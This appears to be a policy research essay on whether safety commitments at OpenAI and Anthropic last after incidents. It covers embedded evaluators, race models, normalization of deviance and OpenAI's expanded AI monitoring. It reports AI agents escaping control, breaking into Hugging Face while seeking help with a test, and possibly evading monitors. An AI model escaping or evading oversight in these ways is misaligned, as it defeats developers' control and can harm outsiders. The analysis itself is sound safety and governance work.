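| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with desks, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
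| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second assessment, of the monitors, still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of the tests of alignment after training | Selected models, tests, results, safety case documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
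| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic can require METR to remove material in narrow categories, but it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Apollo's position at OpenAI is weaker. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but outsiders may be unable to check them because OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.

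OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement within a day but had not matched its access two months later. Zvi points out that none of the four projects covers the main job Amodei had given evaluators, checking whether a company follows its own safety rules. METR had asked OpenAI to allow a broader survey of misaligned behaviour and to let it study internal incidents. During his last week at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it fired in October, saw evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

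The Accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it cited its commitments under the Accord and, according to Zvi, did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord commits companies only to using an outside auditor or evaluator, and a few pilot projects can satisfy that. A shared standard weaker than the best company's practice gives that company's rivals an easier target, but it also brings in companies that might otherwise have done nothing.

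In OpenAI's defence, these are first agreements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI plans further embedded work. Zvi, despite his criticism, calls the four partners credible and the investigations valuable. Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator what it gives METR either. It is creating three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

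Anthropic's example was also not the only influence on OpenAI. California sued OpenAI on the day it signed the agreements, and ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. The rivalry most clearly affected what Altman said in September.

Competition has also limited what evaluators can see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because the same evaluators may work for other companies. METR has to keep its embedded team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

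### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it weaken its safeguards after a rival's unsafe release, but only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that release. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards prevent less harm. Even if OpenAI never uses this exception, rivals affect its decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models and safeguards when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

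The reasoning is fairly convincing for misuse. If ChatGPT refuses to help a criminal, the criminal may get the same help from a less careful company, so the refusal achieves little. The reasoning is much less convincing for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. If an agent escapes from OpenAI's servers and attacks a hospital, another company's release of an unsafe model does not reduce the harm. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise ought to rule out weaker protection against escapes, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition. OpenAI is not known to have used the exception.

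Anthropic's policy had a similar exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI's did. Companies may therefore copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards.

Anthropic went further with the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped a promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It offered published safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

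Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The argument is coherent but convenient, since it lets Anthropic keep earning money in the situation the promise was written for. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic had hoped other companies would make similar promises, and several did at Seoul, but it had little assurance that they would keep them.

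Anthropic changed a written promise and named competition as the reason, even though the admission embarrassed a company known for caution. This is the best single piece of evidence that rivals limit the safety measures a company will accept. It shows less about what Anthropic would do in practice, because a company that no longer promises to pause can still choose to.

### Slowing down alone

OpenAI slowed down while its main competitor carried on in August 2026, days after Anthropic had declined to slow down, and did so again in September. No leading company would do this if rivals strictly set the limit.

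Anthropic's behaviour in August fits the view badly too. OpenAI's pause meant Anthropic would lose less ground by delaying, but the only work Anthropic is known to have paused that month was paused after break-ins by its own models. Over those few weeks, leaders at both companies seem to have been influenced more by the danger they saw in their own systems than by what the other company was doing.

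Anthropic dropped its pledge in February but later decided to delay training for six weeks. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom, Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any safety incident. Something other than the pledge could therefore lead it to wait.

Defenders of the view can answer that all these delays were short. One OpenAI pause lasted two weeks and another at most 11 days, and a competitor can't gain much in that time. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort in August looked genuine, but said its duration would depend partly on market pressure. No frontier developer is known to have unilaterally stopped its main training work for long enough to let a rival release a clearly better model. The claim that rivals set the limit remains plausible for delays that long.

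### Proposals for common limits

By late November, leaders of both companies were asking for rules that would slow everyone at once. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay calling for shared measures of AI progress. Under his proposal, developers would agree in advance how much their monitoring had to improve before they passed each level.

Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in a post on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They wanted the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model does, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models improve.

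A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, arguing that shared rules would let developers be cautious without losing ground. This argument fits the first section's rule. Leaders who would accept a loss of 60 after an incident would refuse a long postponement that set them back 100 against their rivals. If their rivals also had to wait, the loss might fall to 20, and the leaders would agree. Before the incident, however, they would have accepted a loss of only 10, so they would have refused even a shared delay.

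The limits need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI suggested perplexity, together with other tests. People Matters reports that the company calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

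A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers split text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. A second model splits the same passage into 150 tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability. Its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the passage no better. Companies could correct for this by measuring per letter, but they would also need to agree on the texts and keep them out of training.

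According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare across companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI disclosed commercially sensitive information by publishing its own models' figures over time, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

Amodei had published his legislative proposals a few hours before OpenAI's post. He wants a law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

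The two proposals differ most over enforcement. OpenAI did not specify how its limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that it would bind a reluctant company. He argues that a developer such as Meta or xAI could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and that tests achieve nothing unless a bad result has consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic had not announced an agreement on common limits by early December.

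### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies made similar joint promises in the 1980s, and researchers have measured the results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association then adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required all members to commit to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

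In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 plants reported under American law between 1987 and 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. Then they compared members with chemical companies outside the programme.

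Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members after the programme began, and by some of the study's measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that pressure from fellow members is not enough without penalties, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without improving. In a later study covering the years to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

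Like early Responsible Care, the White House Accord followed a public failure and has no penalties. But the studies of Responsible Care measured routine pollution, and the break-in at Hugging Face was more like an accident. Responsible Care might have made accidents less likely without changing a plant's emissions. The Accord also calls for outside evaluation from the start, while Responsible Care added independent certification only in the 2000s. With six signatories, each can watch the others closely, and a broken promise is harder to hide than it was among well over a hundred chemical companies.

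Researchers would struggle to repeat the study for AI. Most of the leading American developers signed the Accord, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. King and Lenox could check members' conduct because federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions in the same way. But frontier developers publish no comparable figures on how often their models escape control, and California learned of more than 80 cases at OpenAI only by investigating.

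## Whether raised willingness lasts

A company that approves costly safeguards after an incident may return to its old habits within a year. People who think incidents influence companies most expect leaders to remember the lesson, but others think competition limits willingness and expect it to fall as soon as a rival gains ground. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The AI industry's record is too short to settle the question, so those who doubt that willingness lasts rely mainly on theory and the history of older industries.

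Willingness can also fade while safeguards stay in place. A company might keep running a monitoring system that its leaders would no longer approve, because switching it off takes work and people would notice.

### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning could also apply to companies. Each rival compares what it gets by deploying first with what it gets if the other deploys first.

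Let V be the value of a safe AGI, q the chance that it turns out safe, X the loss each player suffers if it doesn't, and K the leader's cost of deploying. The follower gets a share f of the value. (Tan uses other letters, some of which have different meanings in the first section's rule.) The payoffs are

leader = (1 − f) × q × V − (1 − q) × X − K

follower = f × q × V − (1 − q) × X

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − q) × X, is the same in both lines, because a disaster caused by the leader also ruins the follower. When a player subtracts one line from the other, that term drops out. As long as f is below one half, leading is better whenever

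V > K / ((1 − 2f) × q)

Tan calls the disappearance of X from this condition the cancellation effect. As an invented example, suppose the winner takes everything, so f is 0, and q is 80%, K is 10 and V is 20.

| Loss from a disaster, X | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 |

A warning event might convince both players that a disaster would be ten times worse, but each would still gain 6 by going first rather than following. Both would therefore deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when X is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when X is 1,000.

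A warning can even speed up a player that thinks it is more careful than its rival. For such a player, going first has an extra benefit equal to X times the difference between the two players' chances of safety. If the difference is ten percentage points, raising X from 100 to 1,000 raises this benefit from 10 to 100. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

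The result depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys a system that is just as dangerous. If both players held back, each would get 0 in the example, which is much better than −14. Tan acknowledges a more hopeful 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from an unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model are deciding whether to start a race, while those in Tan's are already in one. Frontier developers are racing, but the pauses of 2026 suggest that they don't always assume a rival will use every week they give up.

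Liability that falls only on the player at fault doesn't cancel out, because it lowers the leader's payoff and not the follower's. In the example, a liability of 50 raises the V at which leading becomes worthwhile from 12.5 to 25, so a player facing a V of 20 would wait. The liability would have to be 2X to make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both players' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global disaster, but smaller sums would still help.

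Tan wants developers to deposit the penalty before they deploy, because there might be no court left to collect it afterward. They would lose the deposit if they deployed without independent safety certification. In his equation, however, the leading developer pays only if the system turns out unsafe. Losing the deposit after any uncertified deployment would therefore deter developers more than the equation implies.

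Sharing the prize also makes the leader more cautious. If the follower received 40% of the value in the example, the leader would be as cautious as with a liability of 2X. With an equal split, neither player would have a reason to go first. Tan therefore thinks a warning event will slow a race only if it leads to changes like these.

The July break-in differed from Tan's disaster because OpenAI bore much of the harm, through lost research time, investigations and a lawsuit, while its rivals did not. Also, no release in 2026 left the other developers with nothing. The cancellation effect therefore applies better to a final sprint to AGI than to how long OpenAI will keep its monitors running.

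Tan also treats a warning as information about how bad a disaster would be. The break-in probably taught OpenAI's leaders more about how weak their own safeguards were than about the severity of a disaster, and this lowers q. If q falls from 80% to 50% in the example, the advantage of leading disappears. So a warning can slow the race even in Tan's model, but only while leaders keep believing the lower value of q.

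### How warning signs become normal

Leaders may stop believing in the danger if nothing else goes wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In her account, people who break a safety norm without terrible consequences treat their luck as evidence that the practice is safe, and after enough repetitions they regard it as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or weighing lives against money. In the first section's rule, p (the leaders' estimate of the chance of harm) falls even though the danger is as great as before.

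Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had seen that hot gas was damaging the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but every safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather. Earlier, people who wanted to launch would have had to prove it was safe, but by then those who wanted to wait had to prove it was dangerous. Officials overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

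Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had grown used to handling small faults informally without reporting them. When a valve stuck open in March 1979, they got contradictory readings and could not tell what was happening inside the reactor, and part of the core melted. Staff already had relevant information about the plant's faults, but it had not reached people who could act on it.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled objections from the agency's own engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019.

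Barkett and colleagues find four causes in these cases: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, information that gets stuck inside an organisation, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They argue that all four are now present at frontier AI developers.

OpenAI's conduct before the break-in fits much of this, since it continued training after the May escapes and executives rejected two employees' warnings. But OpenAI reacted more harshly to the milder escape in September, which is the opposite of what we would expect from normalisation. That is some evidence against rapid normalisation, though only two months had passed, and normalisation took years before the Challenger disaster.

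The three cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because Barkett and colleagues chose them from among the most thoroughly investigated failures of the past half-century. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same pattern in aviation, health care, rail, nuclear power, and oil and gas. But researchers may be more likely to look for drift where something has already gone wrong, so the review can't show how many organisations avoid it. Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

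### A model caught trying to escape

Buck Shlegeris made a related argument in a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company that relied on its AI system for nearly all its research and caught a copy trying to steal the files needed to run it elsewhere. Staff who wanted to continue could argue that the system had worked for months without trying this, that competitors would overtake the company if it stopped, and that the next model might be no safer. Shlegeris feared that the company would train against the behaviour, fix the security flaw and continue, then do much the same after the next attempt.

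Events in 2026 partly support his view. OpenAI paused some training but resumed it within weeks under new safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use despite its part in the break-in. But OpenAI didn't dismiss the second escape, as he had feared it would, and it accepted more expense and delay than a simple patch would have required.

His scenario was also harder than anything OpenAI faced. The agents in July were looking for help with a test, not trying to free themselves from the company for good. OpenAI could stop its most capable models for up to 11 days without losing most of its researchers' output. A company that depended on AI for nearly all its research would lose far more in that time.

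If the new safeguards work, a careful company would also resume once it had them, so a short pause isn't necessarily evidence of weak willingness. A better test of Shlegeris's prediction is whether OpenAI keeps the safeguards running when they slow down an important release.

### Rockets and drug makers

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied how long lessons last in the space launch industry. They used data on more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They also kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates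 held each year, about 70% of the lessons from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of the lessons from a success.

Organisations learned much less from near misses. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation came off the shuttle Atlantis during launch, and because the mission succeeded, NASA did little about it. The same kind of event destroyed Columbia the next year and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai argues in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that a failure makes executives search for solutions and makes them more open-minded. This fits OpenAI's weak response to its agents' first escapes.

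The retention figures may be much less reliable than they look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual statistical method for such studies on simulated data in which nobody learned anything. Each data set contained 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. The method still indicated that failures improved later performance, and it correctly showed no effect in less than 1% of the data sets.

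Part of the problem is how the method counts past results. Every run of successes between two failures ends with a failure. When an analyst compares attempts with the same number of earlier failures, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and less likely again after each new failure. This pattern appears even in random results.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then studied liver transplants with a method that looks only at the next few attempts after each result. It found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis, one failure made another more likely. The paper did not redo the rocket study, whose extra controls may have reduced the error, and surgery differs from rocketry in many ways. Even so, the 89% figure is weak evidence that AI companies will remember 2026.

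*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) looked more directly at what companies pay attention to. It developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters, 17 years apart, and tested it on drug companies between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error, which could mean withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new one approved, or having to add a prominent warning to a label.

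After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. The effect then weakened, and companies prioritized other goals again until the next error. Francisco Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample showed a company giving equal attention to safety and its other goals.

Companies forget for several reasons, including staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives and pressure from investors. The most common is complacency after a long period without errors, according to Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time*. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that early success in preventing a repeat creates a false sense of security. A safeguard that works can therefore lose support, because leaders see its cost every month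 but not the accidents it prevents.

Patents and trials are indirect measures of what leaders care about. A company may file fewer patents because an error has hurt its finances, and run more trials because a regulator demands them. Both changes would look like a turn towards safety even if the executives' priorities had stayed the same. But a sharp response followed by a slow decline is what we would expect if willingness fades.

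The rocket and drug studies could both be right, since they measured different things. Engineers can keep a redesigned part for decades after executives have lost interest in safety. If the same holds at OpenAI, a repaired network filter would outlast the company's willingness to hold back a model.

### The lapsed promise of computing power

OpenAI has let one costly safety commitment lapse without announcing it. In mid-2023, it promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

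In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, citing people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of computing power was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

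The shortfall is hard to calculate because OpenAI never made the terms clear. One of Fortune's sources did not know whether the team was due 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. At 5% a year, if OpenAI's total computing power had doubled since the promise, the team's yearly share would have been 2.5% of the new total, not far above 2%. But the repeated refusals suggest that leaders were not following even the less generous schedule. The press relied on unnamed sources, though the complaint Jan Leike made when he resigned supports their account.

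The promise was meant to last until 2027, but OpenAI broke up the team within its first year, after the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024. Bloomberg, as relayed by Goldman (2024), reported that the company would fold the team's work into broader research. By August several other safety researchers had also left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). That left fewer people inside with a reason to demand the missing computing power. Between the promise and the break-up, the board also tried and failed to remove Altman, so this case includes the turnover, reorganisation and upheaval at the top that make drug companies forget.

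No disaster had prompted the promise, so it doesn't show how fast willingness fades after one. It does give a reason to discount what OpenAI's leaders say about their intentions. Altman has defended his changing commitments by saying that in AI "things change extremely quickly" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*). In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's pace (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). At the end of November he and Greg Brockman were still asking for shared limits on AI's abilities (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Their stated willingness had lasted four months by then, but the threat of legal action and the public's attention had lasted just as long.

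### What makes a measure hard to undo

Promises seem to last longer when keeping them requires little. Google's weapons pledge lasted nearly seven years and Anthropic's promise to pause about two and a half. Neither required much until a military market or a close race made it harder to keep. The Superalignment promise required scarce chips from the start and failed within a year. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest considering what a measure will require over time as well as what it takes to introduce.

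OpenAI has already paid to build stored web pages and simulated applications for offline training, so continuing to use them should be cheaper than creating them was. Its monitoring is more vulnerable to cuts, because the overhead of about 20% recurs for as long as the monitors run, and the total grows as the company monitors more work. An executive short of chips could free some up by exempting a few kinds of job, without announcing that monitoring had ended.

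Engineers can make such a retreat harder by building a safeguard into the systems that researchers need. For example, nobody can switch off OpenAI's Control Room and carry on working. People could still weaken it by ignoring alerts or raising the level of suspicion that triggers them, much as operators at Three Mile Island drifted from their written procedures.

A law takes the decision away from the company, so OpenAI can't drop the disclosures required by California's SB 53 if its executives lose interest. Federal rules may follow, since the Trump administration is setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. But a legal duty can have little effect if the regulator relies on the company for information, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX.

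Assigning a safety measure to a dedicated team helps only if the team controls what it needs to carry it out. The Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public promise, but it still had to ask executives for chips. If it had had its own hardware and a fixed budget, executives would have found it harder to deny it resources. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to people outside the management chain responsible for releases, and be able to stop a release without those managers overruling them.

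Outsiders can discourage a company from going back on a safety commitment if they can see it happening. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how many chips the Superalignment team received, so the public learned of the shortfall only when insiders talked to reporters. Anthropic and Google removed their promises from published documents, where outsiders could see the change, but criticism didn't stop them. Outside pressure would be more effective if companies published figures that outsiders could check, such as the share of training runs they monitor or how quickly staff stop a run after an alert.

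These protections can also preserve mistakes. A monitor designed for the models of 2026 may be useless against their successors, and a law that names a particular technique could force companies to keep paying for it. Specifying the result a safeguard must achieve, and who checks it, is probably better than specifying the exact method.

### What to watch over the next year

Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from drift by when and how companies revise their safety frameworks. A company that is learning would make its thresholds stricter or more precise after new information about risks, while one that is drifting would make its wording more permissive after competitive events. The record so far is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, while OpenAI rewrote its framework in August after the break-in and new test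 results.

Some of the other evidence should arrive within months.

| What to watch | Sign that willingness has lasted | Sign that it has faded |
|---|---|---|
| The next small escape that harms nobody outside | The company stops the work and investigates, as OpenAI did in September | Staff record it and carry on |
| Monitoring of new models | It still covers all tool use by the most capable models, and staff respond faster | The company adds exemptions or stops publishing response times |
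| Internet access during training at OpenAI | It returns after the company names and tests the safeguards that justify it | It returns soon after a rival's release, with little explanation |
| Apollo Research's four-month agreement with OpenAI | The two renew or widen it in 2027 | It ends without a replacement |
| Framework revisions | Stricter thresholds after new safety findings | More exceptions after rivals' releases |

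The next small escape would be the most informative, because outsiders could compare it with the escapes of May and September 2026. If OpenAI again stopped its most capable models a year after the break-in, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. If a similar escape led only to a patch, that would support their view, unless the company could show that its new safeguards had kept the danger low.

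Another disaster would make the question harder to answer, because willingness would rise again and nobody could tell how far it would otherwise have fallen. A new law would cause a similar problem, since a company that kept its safeguards might be doing so only to obey the law.

A quiet year would be a better test, but outsiders might misread it. A company can report few escapes because its safeguards work or because its staff no longer think small ones are worth reporting. To tell which, someone independent would need to see the internal alerts and how staff responded to each. METR's embedded team might be able to do this at Anthropic, but as of early December no evaluator had an agreement for such broad access at OpenAI.

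## Whether the trigger or earlier preparation decides what is adopted

OpenAI announced its wider monitoring 28 days after it admitted the break-in at Hugging Face, so earlier work may have determined what the company could adopt. If so, safety staff should spend the quiet months building and testing tools. The other explanation is that leaders under enough pressure will pay engineers to build whatever they need, even if no one has started on it. In that case, having a finished prototype matters less than how bad the next incident is and how much the response costs.

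### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known case for preparation is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, a crisis or complaints about existing programmes. Specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Political conditions change with elections and the public mood. A proposal is most likely to be adopted if it is ready when officials recognise a problem and the politics are favourable.

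Developers' willingness to adopt safety measures rises only for short periods, so anyone who waits for one before drafting a proposal is usually too late. Kingdon found that successful advocates keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is prominent. For example, supporters of urban public transport presented it as a solution to congestion, then to pollution, then to the energy shortage.

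In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He found that its effect depends partly on whether organised specialists have something to propose. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each large earthquake to argue for research and preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and they changed the debate in Congress much less. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

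The July break-in fits Birkland's definition well, but the May escapes don't, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about them. Astra's test results are closer to Kingdon's statistics, since they revealed a problem without any public event.

### From Congress to a company

Kingdon adapted his account from Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen's 1972 theory of how universities make decisions, so it should be possible to apply it to a company. AI developers also have something like his three processes. Researchers test safeguards for years, dangers appear when models improve, and executives' priorities change with competition and public attention.

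A bill needs majorities in two chambers, but a few executives can approve a safeguard in an evening and withdraw it just as fast. Advocates inside a company therefore don't need as broad a coalition, though the measures they win are easier to reverse. Secrecy also makes it harder to test whether earlier preparation decides what a company adopts. Bills have public dates, but when a company adopts a measure quickly, an outsider can always suppose that someone had already drafted it.

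A company can also stop the dangerous work while its engineers build the safeguard, whereas Congress could hardly halt every oil tanker while it drafted a law. A pause extends the period in which the company is willing to adopt new measures, so a proposal that nobody had prepared may still be ready in time.

### How much of the monitoring already existed

Most of the central parts already existed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* tested how well monitors could detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. In March 2026, an OpenAI employee wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company's strongest model was reviewing 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The reviewing model saw everything the agent had seen and done, and people received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, the system had been running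 for five months.

| Part of the monitoring | Before the break-in | What OpenAI did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer that reads actions and reasoning | Covered nearly all internal coding and many training runs | Extended it to all tool-using training and tests of its strongest models |
| Fast human review | 30-minute target for serious coding cases | Paged three teams for the gravest alerts and told them to pause the work if in doubt |
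| Review of whole sessions | Built for the long-running model it had withdrawn | Applied it more widely |
| Detectors of a model's internal activity | No known use across training and tests | Added them as an early filter |
| AI investigators that gather further evidence | No known use on this scale | Built separate ones for security and alignment |

Covering the hacking tests therefore mainly meant extending a system that already worked. This fits the two employees' complaint that executives had turned down better monitoring of those tests to keep to the schedule.

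The detectors were newer and less proven. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, as of 29 October OpenAI was sending a random 5% of the activity that passed the detectors for further review, in case they had missed something. Its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic skipped the detectors and went straight to the AI reviewer. So for some of its most important work, OpenAI relied on the type of monitor it had already been using in March.

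In August, OpenAI described a requirement that started at GPT-5.6 Sol's level. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported in October that coverage was complete only for models at least as capable as Astra, and that it extended to "most workloads" for other models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Either extending the system was taking longer than the August announcement suggested, even though the system already worked, or OpenAI had narrowed the requirement.

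Although the monitor was ready, it hadn't been fully tested. A commenter on the March post said that catching everything employees had reported was a low bar, and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. The employee answered that OpenAI's models didn't seem able to disguise their reasoning, and that testing the monitor with such attacks was now a high priority.

### Safety cases for training runs

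Safety cases had long been used in other industries but were much less ready for use in AI training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. By 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy called for an argument that the company had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

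OpenAI nevertheless had a safety case for the training run that failed on 20 September, 61 days after the company admitted the break-in. Nine days after the failure, it published guidelines that treated full safety cases as an aspiration. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi wrote that the company was trying to implement them, and that doing so fully would be a vast improvement, though perhaps not enough.

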